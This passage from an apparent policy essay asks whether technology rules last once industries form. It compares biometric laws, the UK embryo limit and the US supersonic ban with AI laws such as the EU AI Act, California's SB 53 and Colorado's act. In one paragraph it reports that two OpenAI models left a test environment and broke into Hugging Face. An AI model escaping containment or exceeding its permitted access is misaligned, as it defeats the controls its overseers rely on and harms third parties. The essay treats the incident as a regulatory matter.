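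Texas has a similar biometric law, which dates in its present form from 2009. It also requires consent and allows much larger penalties, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. No attorney general brought a case until February 2022, so for about thirteen years a company in Texas could have ignored the law without being sued. That first case was against Facebook's parent company, Meta, three months after it had announced the end of the system, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion. The two laws were nearly the same age and applied to the same product, so most of the difference in their early effect probably came from who could sue.

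Private lawsuits also give some people a financial reason to defend a restriction. Law firms that earn fees from BIPA cases have invested in the law, much as the firm in Coate and Morris's model invests in a subsidised sector. Civil liberties groups also helped defend the law. The ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others filed a joint brief in the Rosenbach case, according to a lawyer who worked on the brief and wrote about it for the consumer group Public Citizen.

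Bills to weaken the law have come up repeatedly in the Illinois General Assembly. *HB5374*, from the 2019–2020 session, would have required 30 days' notice before a lawsuit and set a one-year deadline for people who gave notice. *HB0560* (2021) would have deleted the general right to sue. Neither became law. Their failure is limited evidence of the influence of the law's defenders, because the main sponsor of both was the leader of the Republican minority, and most bills from the minority party fail regardless of subject.

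Lawsuits can also endanger a law, since large awards give companies a reason to attack it. The 2024 amendment followed directly from a case that the plaintiff had won. Some companies avoid lawsuits by keeping products out of Illinois. Sony, for example, does not sell its robot dog there, because the dog recognises faces. Customers in Illinois who want one have some reason to resent the law, but probably not enough to campaign against it.

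### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984 a British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about that point. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people see the streak as the beginning of an individual. Warnock admitted that another number might have worked, but she wanted one that people could enforce. "Everyone can count up to 14," she said, according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

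Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research was partly a permission to do the research. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned research on embryos, though the bill later ran out of time. When the government published its own plans, it offered MPs a choice between strict limits and what amounted to a complete ban. Veitch's *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* reported that fertility researchers were preparing for "a major battle" to keep their work legal. They won in 1990 with the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act*, which allows research under licence until the primitive streak appears or 14 days have passed, whichever comes first. Anyone who goes further risks up to ten years in prison. Scientists therefore had a reason to defend a limit on their own work, since reopening the question might have led to a ban.

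It also did not interfere with their work. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that laboratories at the time could keep embryos alive for only a few days. Fertility clinics, the one large industry that handles embryos, usually transfer them to the womb within six days and have no use for older ones.

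That changed for researchers in 2016, when teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and then destroyed them to stay within the limit. In a commentary published with the studies, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues wrote that the rule had worked "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it", according to The Verge Today. They wanted scientists and policymakers to reconsider the rule. Hyun's point supports Smajdor's, although Hyun favoured revisiting the limit and Smajdor distrusts the scientists who want to extend it.

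The limit then developed differently as a guideline and as law. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, had forbidden work past 14 days since 2006. In May 2021 it took such work off its list of forbidden research without setting a new limit. It called for public discussion and told scientists to seek special review where national law allowed the work. Scientists thus relaxed their own guideline five years after it began to matter, much as the NIH had relaxed its guidelines on genetic engineering.

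In Britain only Parliament can change the 14-day limit on embryo research, and it has not done so. In late 2024 the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), proposed letting researchers apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The HFEA argues that research after day 14 could provide valuable information. Parliament would also have to remove or change the Act's reference to the primitive streak, which would otherwise still end every experiment at around two weeks. An article in PoliticsHome criticised the government for never formally responding to the HFEA's wider 2023 proposals for modernising the Act.

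On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, recommended a maximum of 30 days, long enough to study how the neural tube closes to form the brain and spinal cord. Each project's licence would set its own limit. The campaign group Right To Life UK, which opposes the proposal, accuses the HFEA of ignoring overwhelming opposition in its own public consultation. People choose whether to answer such consultations, so those who do are a poor sample of the public. The Nuffield Council instead organised a public dialogue, including a summit of 110 citizens, and concluded that people wanted a clear legal limit but did not insist on 14 days. Smajdor objects that the public heard about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain most.

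Since 2023, researchers have grown structures from stem cells that resemble embryos of about 14 days. These "embryo models" do not come from an egg and sperm, and the 14-day limit in the Act does not clearly cover them. If the models become good enough, the limit may matter less to scientists and, like the home recording law, could remain in force with little effect.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land

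An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves, which people along its whole supersonic route hear as a loud bang called a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government flew jets over Oklahoma City for six months, producing more than 1,200 booms, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with them. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission.

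The FAA regulated speed because it could not reliably measure and control booms, and researchers could not agree on an acceptable level. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency recognised even then that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. It therefore created a permit that allowed manufacturers to demonstrate this.

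American manufacturers had little reason to object, because Congress had ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. The Anglo-French Concorde started passenger service in 1976. It crossed the Atlantic supersonically and slowed near land. For a while, the airline Braniff flew it between Washington and Dallas at just under the speed of sound. Only two airlines bought Concordes, and both retired them in 2003.

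The ban was one of several obstacles to supersonic airliners. It ruled out supersonic flights from New York to Los Angeles, but Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, before the FAA issued the ban in March. Airlines could see the ban coming because the FAA had proposed it in 1970, but Concorde was also expensive to buy, had a short range and used a lot of fuel. It is hard to say how many supersonic airliners would have existed without the ban.

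For decades the FAA had few reasons to revisit the ban. It considered rules on engine noise at airports in 1986 and 1990, then dropped them in 1994. It has issued only four permits for supersonic flight in more than fifty years, the first in 2003 for SpaceShipOne, a privately built spacecraft. Companies later returned to supersonic aircraft. Boom Supersonic, founded in 2014, wanted to build an airliner, and several others worked on business jets. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to modernise its rules, and in 2021 the agency simplified the permit procedure.

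On 10 February 2025 Boom used its permit to show that an aircraft could break the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground. The technique, Mach cutoff, relies on sound travelling faster in the warmer air near the ground. At the right height, speed and weather, this bends the shock waves back upwards before they reach the ground. Four months later President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by December 2025. The agency held eight meetings with manufacturers and trade associations in August, but it missed the deadline and published its proposal on 2 July 2026.

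The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the pressure change an aircraft causes at the ground. The change would have to stay below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. An operator would have to show that it meets the limit once for each type of aircraft, instead of applying for every test area. The rule would not be enough by itself, because the FAA must also set noise standards for takeoff and landing, which the executive order calls for by June 2027.

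Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* describes the position in August 2026, when the FAA was taking comments until the 17th. The House had already passed a bill by voice vote setting a statutory deadline for removing the ban on supersonic flight over land, and a Senate committee had approved a similar bill in July. The citizens' groups that campaigned against sonic booms in the 1960s had long since dispersed. Lifting the ban has met less opposition than drone right-of-way rules have met from pilots of small aircraft.

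If the FAA adopts this version, the ban's purpose would survive, because people on the ground would still be free of booms. The FAA would also have corrected its crude proxy for booms. Collingridge would probably have approved of the correction, though not of the fifty-three years it took. The risk is that manufacturers will later ask for a looser limit, since the pressure limit would exclude aircraft designed to produce a quiet boom, such as NASA's experimental X-59.

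| Rule | Adopted | Commercial arrival | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US ban on supersonic flight over land | 1973 | 1976, Concorde | In force in August; replacement proposed |
| British 14-day limit | 1990 | None; embryos grown for 12 to 13 days in 2016 | In force; the regulator wants 28 days |
| Stem cell society's 14-day limit | 2006 | None; as above | Dropped in 2021 |
| Illinois biometric law | 2008 | 2011, face recognition on Facebook | In force; damages cut in 2024 |
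| Texas biometric law | 2009 | 2011 | In force; first enforced in 2022 |

### Untested or defended?

A restriction can last because nobody challenged it or because its defenders could enforce it against people who did, and its age doesn't show which. At the base rate, only about one rule in eleven would last 53 years unchanged, so the supersonic ban looks very robust if we count from its start. If its real test began only when companies started to invest again in the 2010s, it lasted about a decade, as nearly two in three ordinary rules do. The same is true of the embryo limit, counted from 2016. Rules for technologies that never arrived raise the same problem, but here the technologies came late.

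Several kinds of evidence would help:

- Enforcement. A defended rule leaves a trail of cases, fines or abandoned projects, like the hundreds of lawsuits in Illinois and the embryos that both teams destroyed in 2016. The supersonic ban has left four permits.
- Failed attempts at repeal, especially if the people seeking repeal had money and a majority was within reach. Illinois has the failed bills, but not the close majority.
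- Behaviour elsewhere. If firms sell a product in places without the rule and hold it back where the rule applies, the rule is doing something. Sony's robot dog passes this test. Supersonic flight can't, because many other countries also restrict it over land.
- The rate of change before and after the technology becomes practical. A sharp rise afterwards suggests that the earlier calm came from a lack of opponents.

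On this evidence, the Illinois law was defended, and the supersonic ban was mostly untested. The embryo limit was untested until 2016 and has remained in British law for the ten years since, though Parliament may just not have got round to reconsidering it. A vote on the Nuffield Council's proposal would be a better test, because researchers can now approach the limit, many want to exceed it, and the regulator supports them. If MPs still kept the limit, its survival would be hard to attribute to a lack of challengers.

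## What has happened to AI rules so far

For decades, hardly anyone wanted to break Britain's embryo limit or the American ban on supersonic flight. AI laws have had no such quiet period. Companies lobbied against several while they were still drafts, and legislators in Europe and Colorado postponed the main duties in their AI laws before those duties took effect.

### Do AI rules count as pre-commercial?

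By the definition used here, most AI rules were not written before the technology commercialized. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 reasonably marks the commercial arrival of general-purpose AI, which more than a billion people now use. Every AI law discussed below passed after that date. Banks and employers had also been using older software to score borrowers and sort CVs for years before anyone proposed a law about it. Wansley's short period before firms organise was already over by the time these laws passed.

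Rules for the largest AI models come closer to being written before the technology is commercialized. In 2023 and 2024, officials worried about dangers that the models then on sale did not clearly pose, such as help with making biological weapons. Several governments therefore set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, higher than most or all existing models had used, and regulated models above it.

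A rule is truly early only if it covers a capability that doesn't exist yet. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban is law, so it is too soon to tell whether either would survive the technology's arrival. People also disagree about whether these rules would be early. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise today's AI. AI systems also already write much of the code at the companies that develop them.

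Even a rule written for a future AI capability would face an established industry. When the NIH wrote its guidelines on genetic engineering in 1976, Genentech was a few months old. The companies most likely to build superintelligence, by contrast, are among the richest in the world and already employ lobbyists. What has happened to current AI rules is therefore relevant to future ones, even though the current rules came after AI was commercialized.

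### How general-purpose models got into the EU's AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which set rules for AI according to its use. The draft banned a few practices and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and exam marking, and on AI that keeps products such as lifts or medical devices safe. Most other uses faced few or no requirements.

The EU's draft AI Act regulated AI systems according to their use, so it barely covered models that can do many things, such as write a poem or screen a job applicant. Some governments had begun to draft provisions for such models before ChatGPT appeared, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for them. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph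 Alpha respectively. In December, negotiators agreed on a compromise that required technical documentation and a copyright policy for all general-purpose models, plus safety testing and incident reports for those posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

The EU took long enough to pass the AI Act that it was able to update the draft to fit the product that reached the market. If it had finished in 2022, the law might have resembled the electronic money directive, which described chip cards just as customers were choosing something else.

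The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages until August 2027.

### Who wanted a delay

In June 2025 Poland raised the idea of pausing the AI rules with the other EU governments, and the Czech Republic wanted a pause of at least two years. In July, 46 executives asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). They included executives from the AI developer Mistral, but also from Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the chip-equipment maker ASML. In the disputes over taxis and stablecoins, an older industry had wanted limits on a newer one, but here many older companies were the AI industry's customers and wanted the limits postponed.

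The European Commission at first refused to delay the AI Act. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 4 July that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", according to *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

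Its main reason was practical. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that turn the Act's general goals, such as accuracy and robustness, into tests that a company can pass. Many governments were also late. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline was the previous August. Without national authorities, nobody could approve the independent companies that were supposed to check high-risk systems.

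The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, give this explanation. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* puts more weight on competitiveness and places the law in a wider campaign to cut red tape. Both explanations seem to be true, for different parts of the law. Missing standards are a good reason to delay a duty that depends on them, but they don't explain why the Commission also wanted to drop companies' duty to train their staff to understand AI. The Commission estimated that dropping the training duty would save businesses about €223 million a year, more than the €68 million to €204 million it expected from the delay, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

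The Commission did not publish a separate impact assessment because it regarded the changes as technical. It conceded that complying with the original Act might cost more than it had estimated. Telecoms companies wanted a longer delay. Consumer groups, trade unions and digital rights organisations opposed reopening the Act, and the European data protection authorities objected to some of the cuts.

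The opponents won back part of what the Commission had proposed to remove. Companies must still take measures to support AI literacy, though they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Providers who decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk must still register it, on a shorter form. But the delay itself had wide support, and the responsible committees in Parliament approved their version by 101 votes to 9. Michael McNamara of Ireland, one of the two members who led the work, had said the previous year, according to IAPP, that a delay was acceptable but that a long one could make the law lose the momentum it needed.

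The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

### What the amendment changed

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
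| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission had suggested tying the start of the high-risk rules to the standards. The rules would have applied six or twelve months after it confirmed that companies had the tools to comply, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the governments made those dates fixed, as CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked. Companies now know when the rules start, but finishing the standards early can't bring the dates forward.

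The delay also enlarges a permanent exemption. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Under the old date, a CV-screening program first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now its maker can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. The amendment also clarifies that selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. Companies often redesign AI software, so many systems may lose the exemption quickly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

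Other changes narrowed the Act. AI in machinery moves to separate machinery rules, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to those rules by August 2028. A component no longer counts as a safety component merely because it is inside a regulated product. Some of the lighter treatment the Act had reserved for small firms now extends to somewhat larger ones.

The amendment also tightened the Act. Apps that "undress" people in photographs had spread since 2024, and the amendment bans both products made for this purpose and general image generators without adequate safeguards against it. The Commission's AI Office became the sole regulator of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. For those systems, it can now enter offices, copy records and fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

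Legislators have kept some of the AI Act's requirements, tightened others, weakened a few and postponed the largest part of the Act. This partly fits the prediction that statutes remain law while exemptions reduce their effect, but legislators also changed the text itself within about two years of adopting it.

### The rules for large models started on time

The executives had wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well, but it did not. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendment did not suspend any duty that already applied. The duties on these models had applied since August 2025, so postponing them would have meant suspending rules already in force, which is harder to present as extra time to prepare.

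The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models also depended less on other people's work. In July 2025, about two months late, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explained how developers could comply. Most of the leading developers signed it, though Meta refused. The AI Office enforces the rules centrally, so it did not have to wait for 27 governments. The rules also require things that the largest companies say they mostly do already, including documentation and safety testing. They may have survived partly because they demand little, but we can't yet tell from the record how much that mattered compared with the other explanations.

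Companies still want looser terms. Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that CCIA called the computing threshold outdated and wanted the EU to raise it.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post (Gao). By October, Euronews was describing such incidents as the first test of the rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission has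 since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and civil society groups are still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The break-in came just as enforcement began, which may help keep the rules in place.

### An American rule that ended as its subject arrived

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. The threshold was several times the estimated figure for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and no public model is thought to have crossed it before early 2025. By that measure, the reporting rule was the only adopted rule considered here that was written before the models it covered existed.

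President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The rule ended at about the time the first models it was meant for appeared, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and the SEC's staff cancelled their accounting bulletin on crypto in a similar way three days later. The Commerce Department had proposed a regular reporting system in September 2024 that would have been a little harder to remove, but had not finished it before the revocation.

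Trump later brought back a milder version of the idea. By June 2026 he had signed an order asking some AI companies to let the government review frontier models for 30 days before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Compliance is voluntary, unlike under Biden's order.

### California and New York

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. If a violation caused serious harm, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and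 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones could be as dangerous, and might give the public a false sense of security.

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. The law leaves out SB 1047's audits and its ban on releasing dangerous models. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that bills which fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has not been significantly amended so far.

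New York's RAISE Act lost much of its content after legislators passed it. The version they approved in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers would rather obey one standard than several, and other states copied California's, as they did with ride-hailing.

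Both laws look intact because the companies' objections weakened them before the governors signed. A count of surviving AI laws can easily miss this. If a weak law lasts longer than a strong one would have, the count will exaggerate how much regulation has survived.

### Colorado rewrites its law before it starts

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law. It covered companies that made or used AI for important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. They had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and assess the effects of their systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it but voiced concerns and called for revisions before it took effect, according to the National Law Review.

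The law was due to start in February 2026. In August 2025, legislators could not agree on a rewrite, so they moved the date to 30 June 2026. Industry criticism continued, and Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged the law in court. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

Colorado's new law applies to technology that materially influences decisions about consumers. It drops the earlier act's duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). People who receive a bad decision can correct wrong information about themselves and, in some cases, ask for a human to review the decision. Many of the industries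 most likely to make such decisions are exempt, the privacy group EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Goodwin links the rewrite of Colorado's AI law to worries about overregulation, citing federal efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its AI Act as signs of those worries. The EU agreement can hardly have influenced the bill, because negotiators reached it only about a week before Polis signed. Federal pressure is a more plausible influence. EPIC calls the Colorado law a prime target of the Trump administration, and Polis had supported a federal ban on state AI regulation.

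Colorado's law also had few defenders with money at stake. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so private lawyers can't earn fees by suing under it, whereas they can under the Illinois biometric law.

### Attempts to override the states

| Date | Attempt | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1 |
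| November 2025 | Republican leaders tried to revive the ban, with the annual defence bill as one possible vehicle | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold some federal funds from states that have them | Senators Murphy and Schatz introduced a bill to cancel the order |
| June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft barring state laws on AI development for three years | More than 200 state legislators objected |
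| July 2026 | The same two, with four colleagues, introduced the FRONTIER Act | Narrower pre-emption than in the draft |

Attempts to block state AI laws have become more modest. The first would have blocked most state regulation for ten years without replacing it. The June draft covered only laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to The Daily Signal, and left states free to regulate what happens once a model is in use. It also offered federal rules in return, including safety transparency and incident reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. One safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

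The narrower clause would spare laws on the use of AI, like Colorado's, and target laws on how companies develop the largest models, like SB 53 and RAISE. Frontier rules would therefore be the first eliminated under a compromise that protects most other state AI laws.

AI companies have so far done worse in Congress than Uber and Lyft did in state legislatures, even though they are much richer. One reason is that the opposition comes from both parties. 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans signed the letter against the June draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the ten-year ban. Another reason is the federal system. A state legislature can simply cancel a city's rule, but senators answer to voters in the states whose laws they would override, and state politicians defend their own powers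 whatever they think of AI.

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, accept outside audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Its sponsors narrowed the clause pre-empting state laws after seven weeks of consultation, according to their statement on Capitol Releases. The audits would go further than SB 53, so this version could leave developers with stricter duties than the state laws it displaces. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Axios had expected that the Democrats' own framework would probably replace it if they won the House.

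### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, to manage risks in "high-impact" uses such as health care and lending, and to assess the safety of models above a computing threshold. But the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is a small amount for a major developer.

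The law's text is unchanged, and companies formally have to obey it. The arrangement resembles the FAA's six-month pause in enforcing remote identification for drones, but this one can't end before January 2027.

### How fast AI rules have changed

| Rule | Adopted | First change | Kind of change | Time elapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, reporting threshold | October 2023 | January 2025 | Revoked by the next president | 15 months |
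| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | August 2025 | Postponed, then replaced by a narrower law in May 2026 | 15 months |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | July 2026 | High-risk duties postponed; some duties cut, bans and powers added | 25 months |
| California SB 1047 | Never; vetoed September 2024 | None | Passed in weaker form as SB 53 | 12 months to SB 53 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | January 2026 | Fines suspended for at least a year | 13 months |
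| California SB 53 | September 2025 | None | In force | 14 months so far |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Early 2026 | Weakened as agreed at signing | A few months |

Leaving out SB 1047, these six rules have been exposed to change for a combined total of about ten years. At the base rate of 4.5% a year, we would expect less than one of them to have changed substantially or ended. The executive order and Colorado's law clearly have, and the EU's amendment is arguably a third case. At the base rate, two or more would occur about one time in thirteen. That suggests AI rules change faster than ordinary ones, but two events in ten years are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 70% a year. The six are also rules that people write about, so they may not be representative.

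The change of president explains what happened to the executive order better than AI does. Colorado and the EU are better evidence of what an established industry can do, because companies publicly asked for changes and legislators then made them.

### What postponement does

Postponement is common in ordinary regulation, as Wagner and colleagues found at OSHA. It is easy to win because legislators can vote for it while still supporting the rule. The rule's start date also sets a deadline for acting. In the final weeks in both Brussels and Denver, lawmakers had to either pass a change or let the duties start before companies and officials were ready, and even people who like the law may prefer the change then.

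Delay sometimes protects a rule, because a rule that fails publicly in its first month may not be tried again. If the EU's high-risk duties had begun in August 2026 without standards, companies could have pulled products or ignored the law, and many governments would have had no authority to act.

But a delay also changes who will be there to argue when the new date arrives. Companies keep building products assuming the old terms will hold, making the sunk investments that Coate and Morris describe. The people who would gain from the rule don't get the same chance to invest. Independent testing companies, for example, stand to earn money from checking high-risk systems under the EU Act, and their trade association criticised governments for missing the original deadlines. They can't build much of a business on a duty that hasn't started, so the delay holds back one of the few groups with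 a commercial reason to defend the law.

A rule that has never applied also provides no evidence of its effects. Both sides in Colorado argued about forecasts of what the 2024 law would cost and prevent, and the legislature repealed it before anyone could check them. The delay gave the law's opponents a second legislative session to try again, after they failed to agree on a rewrite in the first. In the EU, another amending law like the one just passed would be enough to postpone the rules again or cut them more deeply.

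The reason given for a delay can be checked against what happens later. The FAA gave a practical reason for its pause on drone identification, and it enforced the rule once the announced period ended. Colorado's legislators postponed their law to make time for a rewrite, and the rewrite removed its central duty. The EU's stated reason is mostly practical, like the FAA's. If the standards are published and the national authorities are working by December 2027, it would be hard to attribute another delay to a lack of preparation.

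## Design choices that make a rule for frontier AI more or less likely to last

Lawmakers can control how they write a rule, but not how rich AI companies will be when it starts to constrain them. The older cases give some guidance on which designs last, though few of those designs have faced an industry as large as AI.

### Thresholds based on training computation

Most rules for frontier AI apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ and reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York and Illinois use California's definition, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from a technology policy think tank.

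Counting the operations used to train a model made sense for several reasons. For years AI improved mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that regulators could track the resources this takes and use "scaling laws" to predict roughly how capable the resulting model would be. The burden of regulation would also fall on a few big companies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that a developer can estimate its training computation before it starts but can test a model's abilities only after training. Governor Newsom had asked for their report in the month he vetoed SB 1047.

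That same month, September 2024, OpenAI released the first of its o1 models, which reason at length before they answer. OpenAI had trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Such models do better on many tasks when they use more computing power to answer. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

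No threshold in force counts the operations a model uses to answer prompts, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of these rules. Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones or training a small model to imitate a large one. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). If that is right, GPT-5 was above the EU's threshold and below California's.

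It is also unclear which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining, 1 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, 2 × 10²⁵ to have another model write practice material, and 2 × 10²⁵ on runs that crashed. The total is 7 × 10²⁵ without the last two items and 1.1 × 10²⁶ with them, so the same model could be above or below a 10²⁶ threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer such questions differently and companies to count their operations in ways that keep them just below the limit.

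A threshold can also cover too much. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. And a fixed threshold gives little protection if developers learn to train dangerous models on many small, unmonitored computer clusters, a risk that *The Closing Window* (2026) examines.

The older cases suggest that a computation threshold will stay in law while the set of models it covers changes. The FAA banned supersonic speed because it couldn't regulate booms directly, and it kept the ban for decades after better measures became possible. A number is easy to correct, but only if officials have the power to do so. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and it can classify a model on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. Bommasani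 and colleagues think computation works best as an easy first filter, and that officials should be able to replace the measure as well as the number. Officials could also use that power to weaken the rule, and technology companies have already asked the EU to raise its threshold.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place the duties on companies. A law might cover any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research, whatever training method it uses. American law often regulates financial firms and insurers at the company level because their products change quickly. A rule on the company can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems.

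Bommasani and colleagues warn against using general measures of company size to decide which companies a rule covers. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built a very influential model, while a rule based on the number of employees would cover large firms in other industries that were only trying out AI. A test based on AI spending would exclude those firms, but it would still miss a dangerous model that a small developer had built cheaply.

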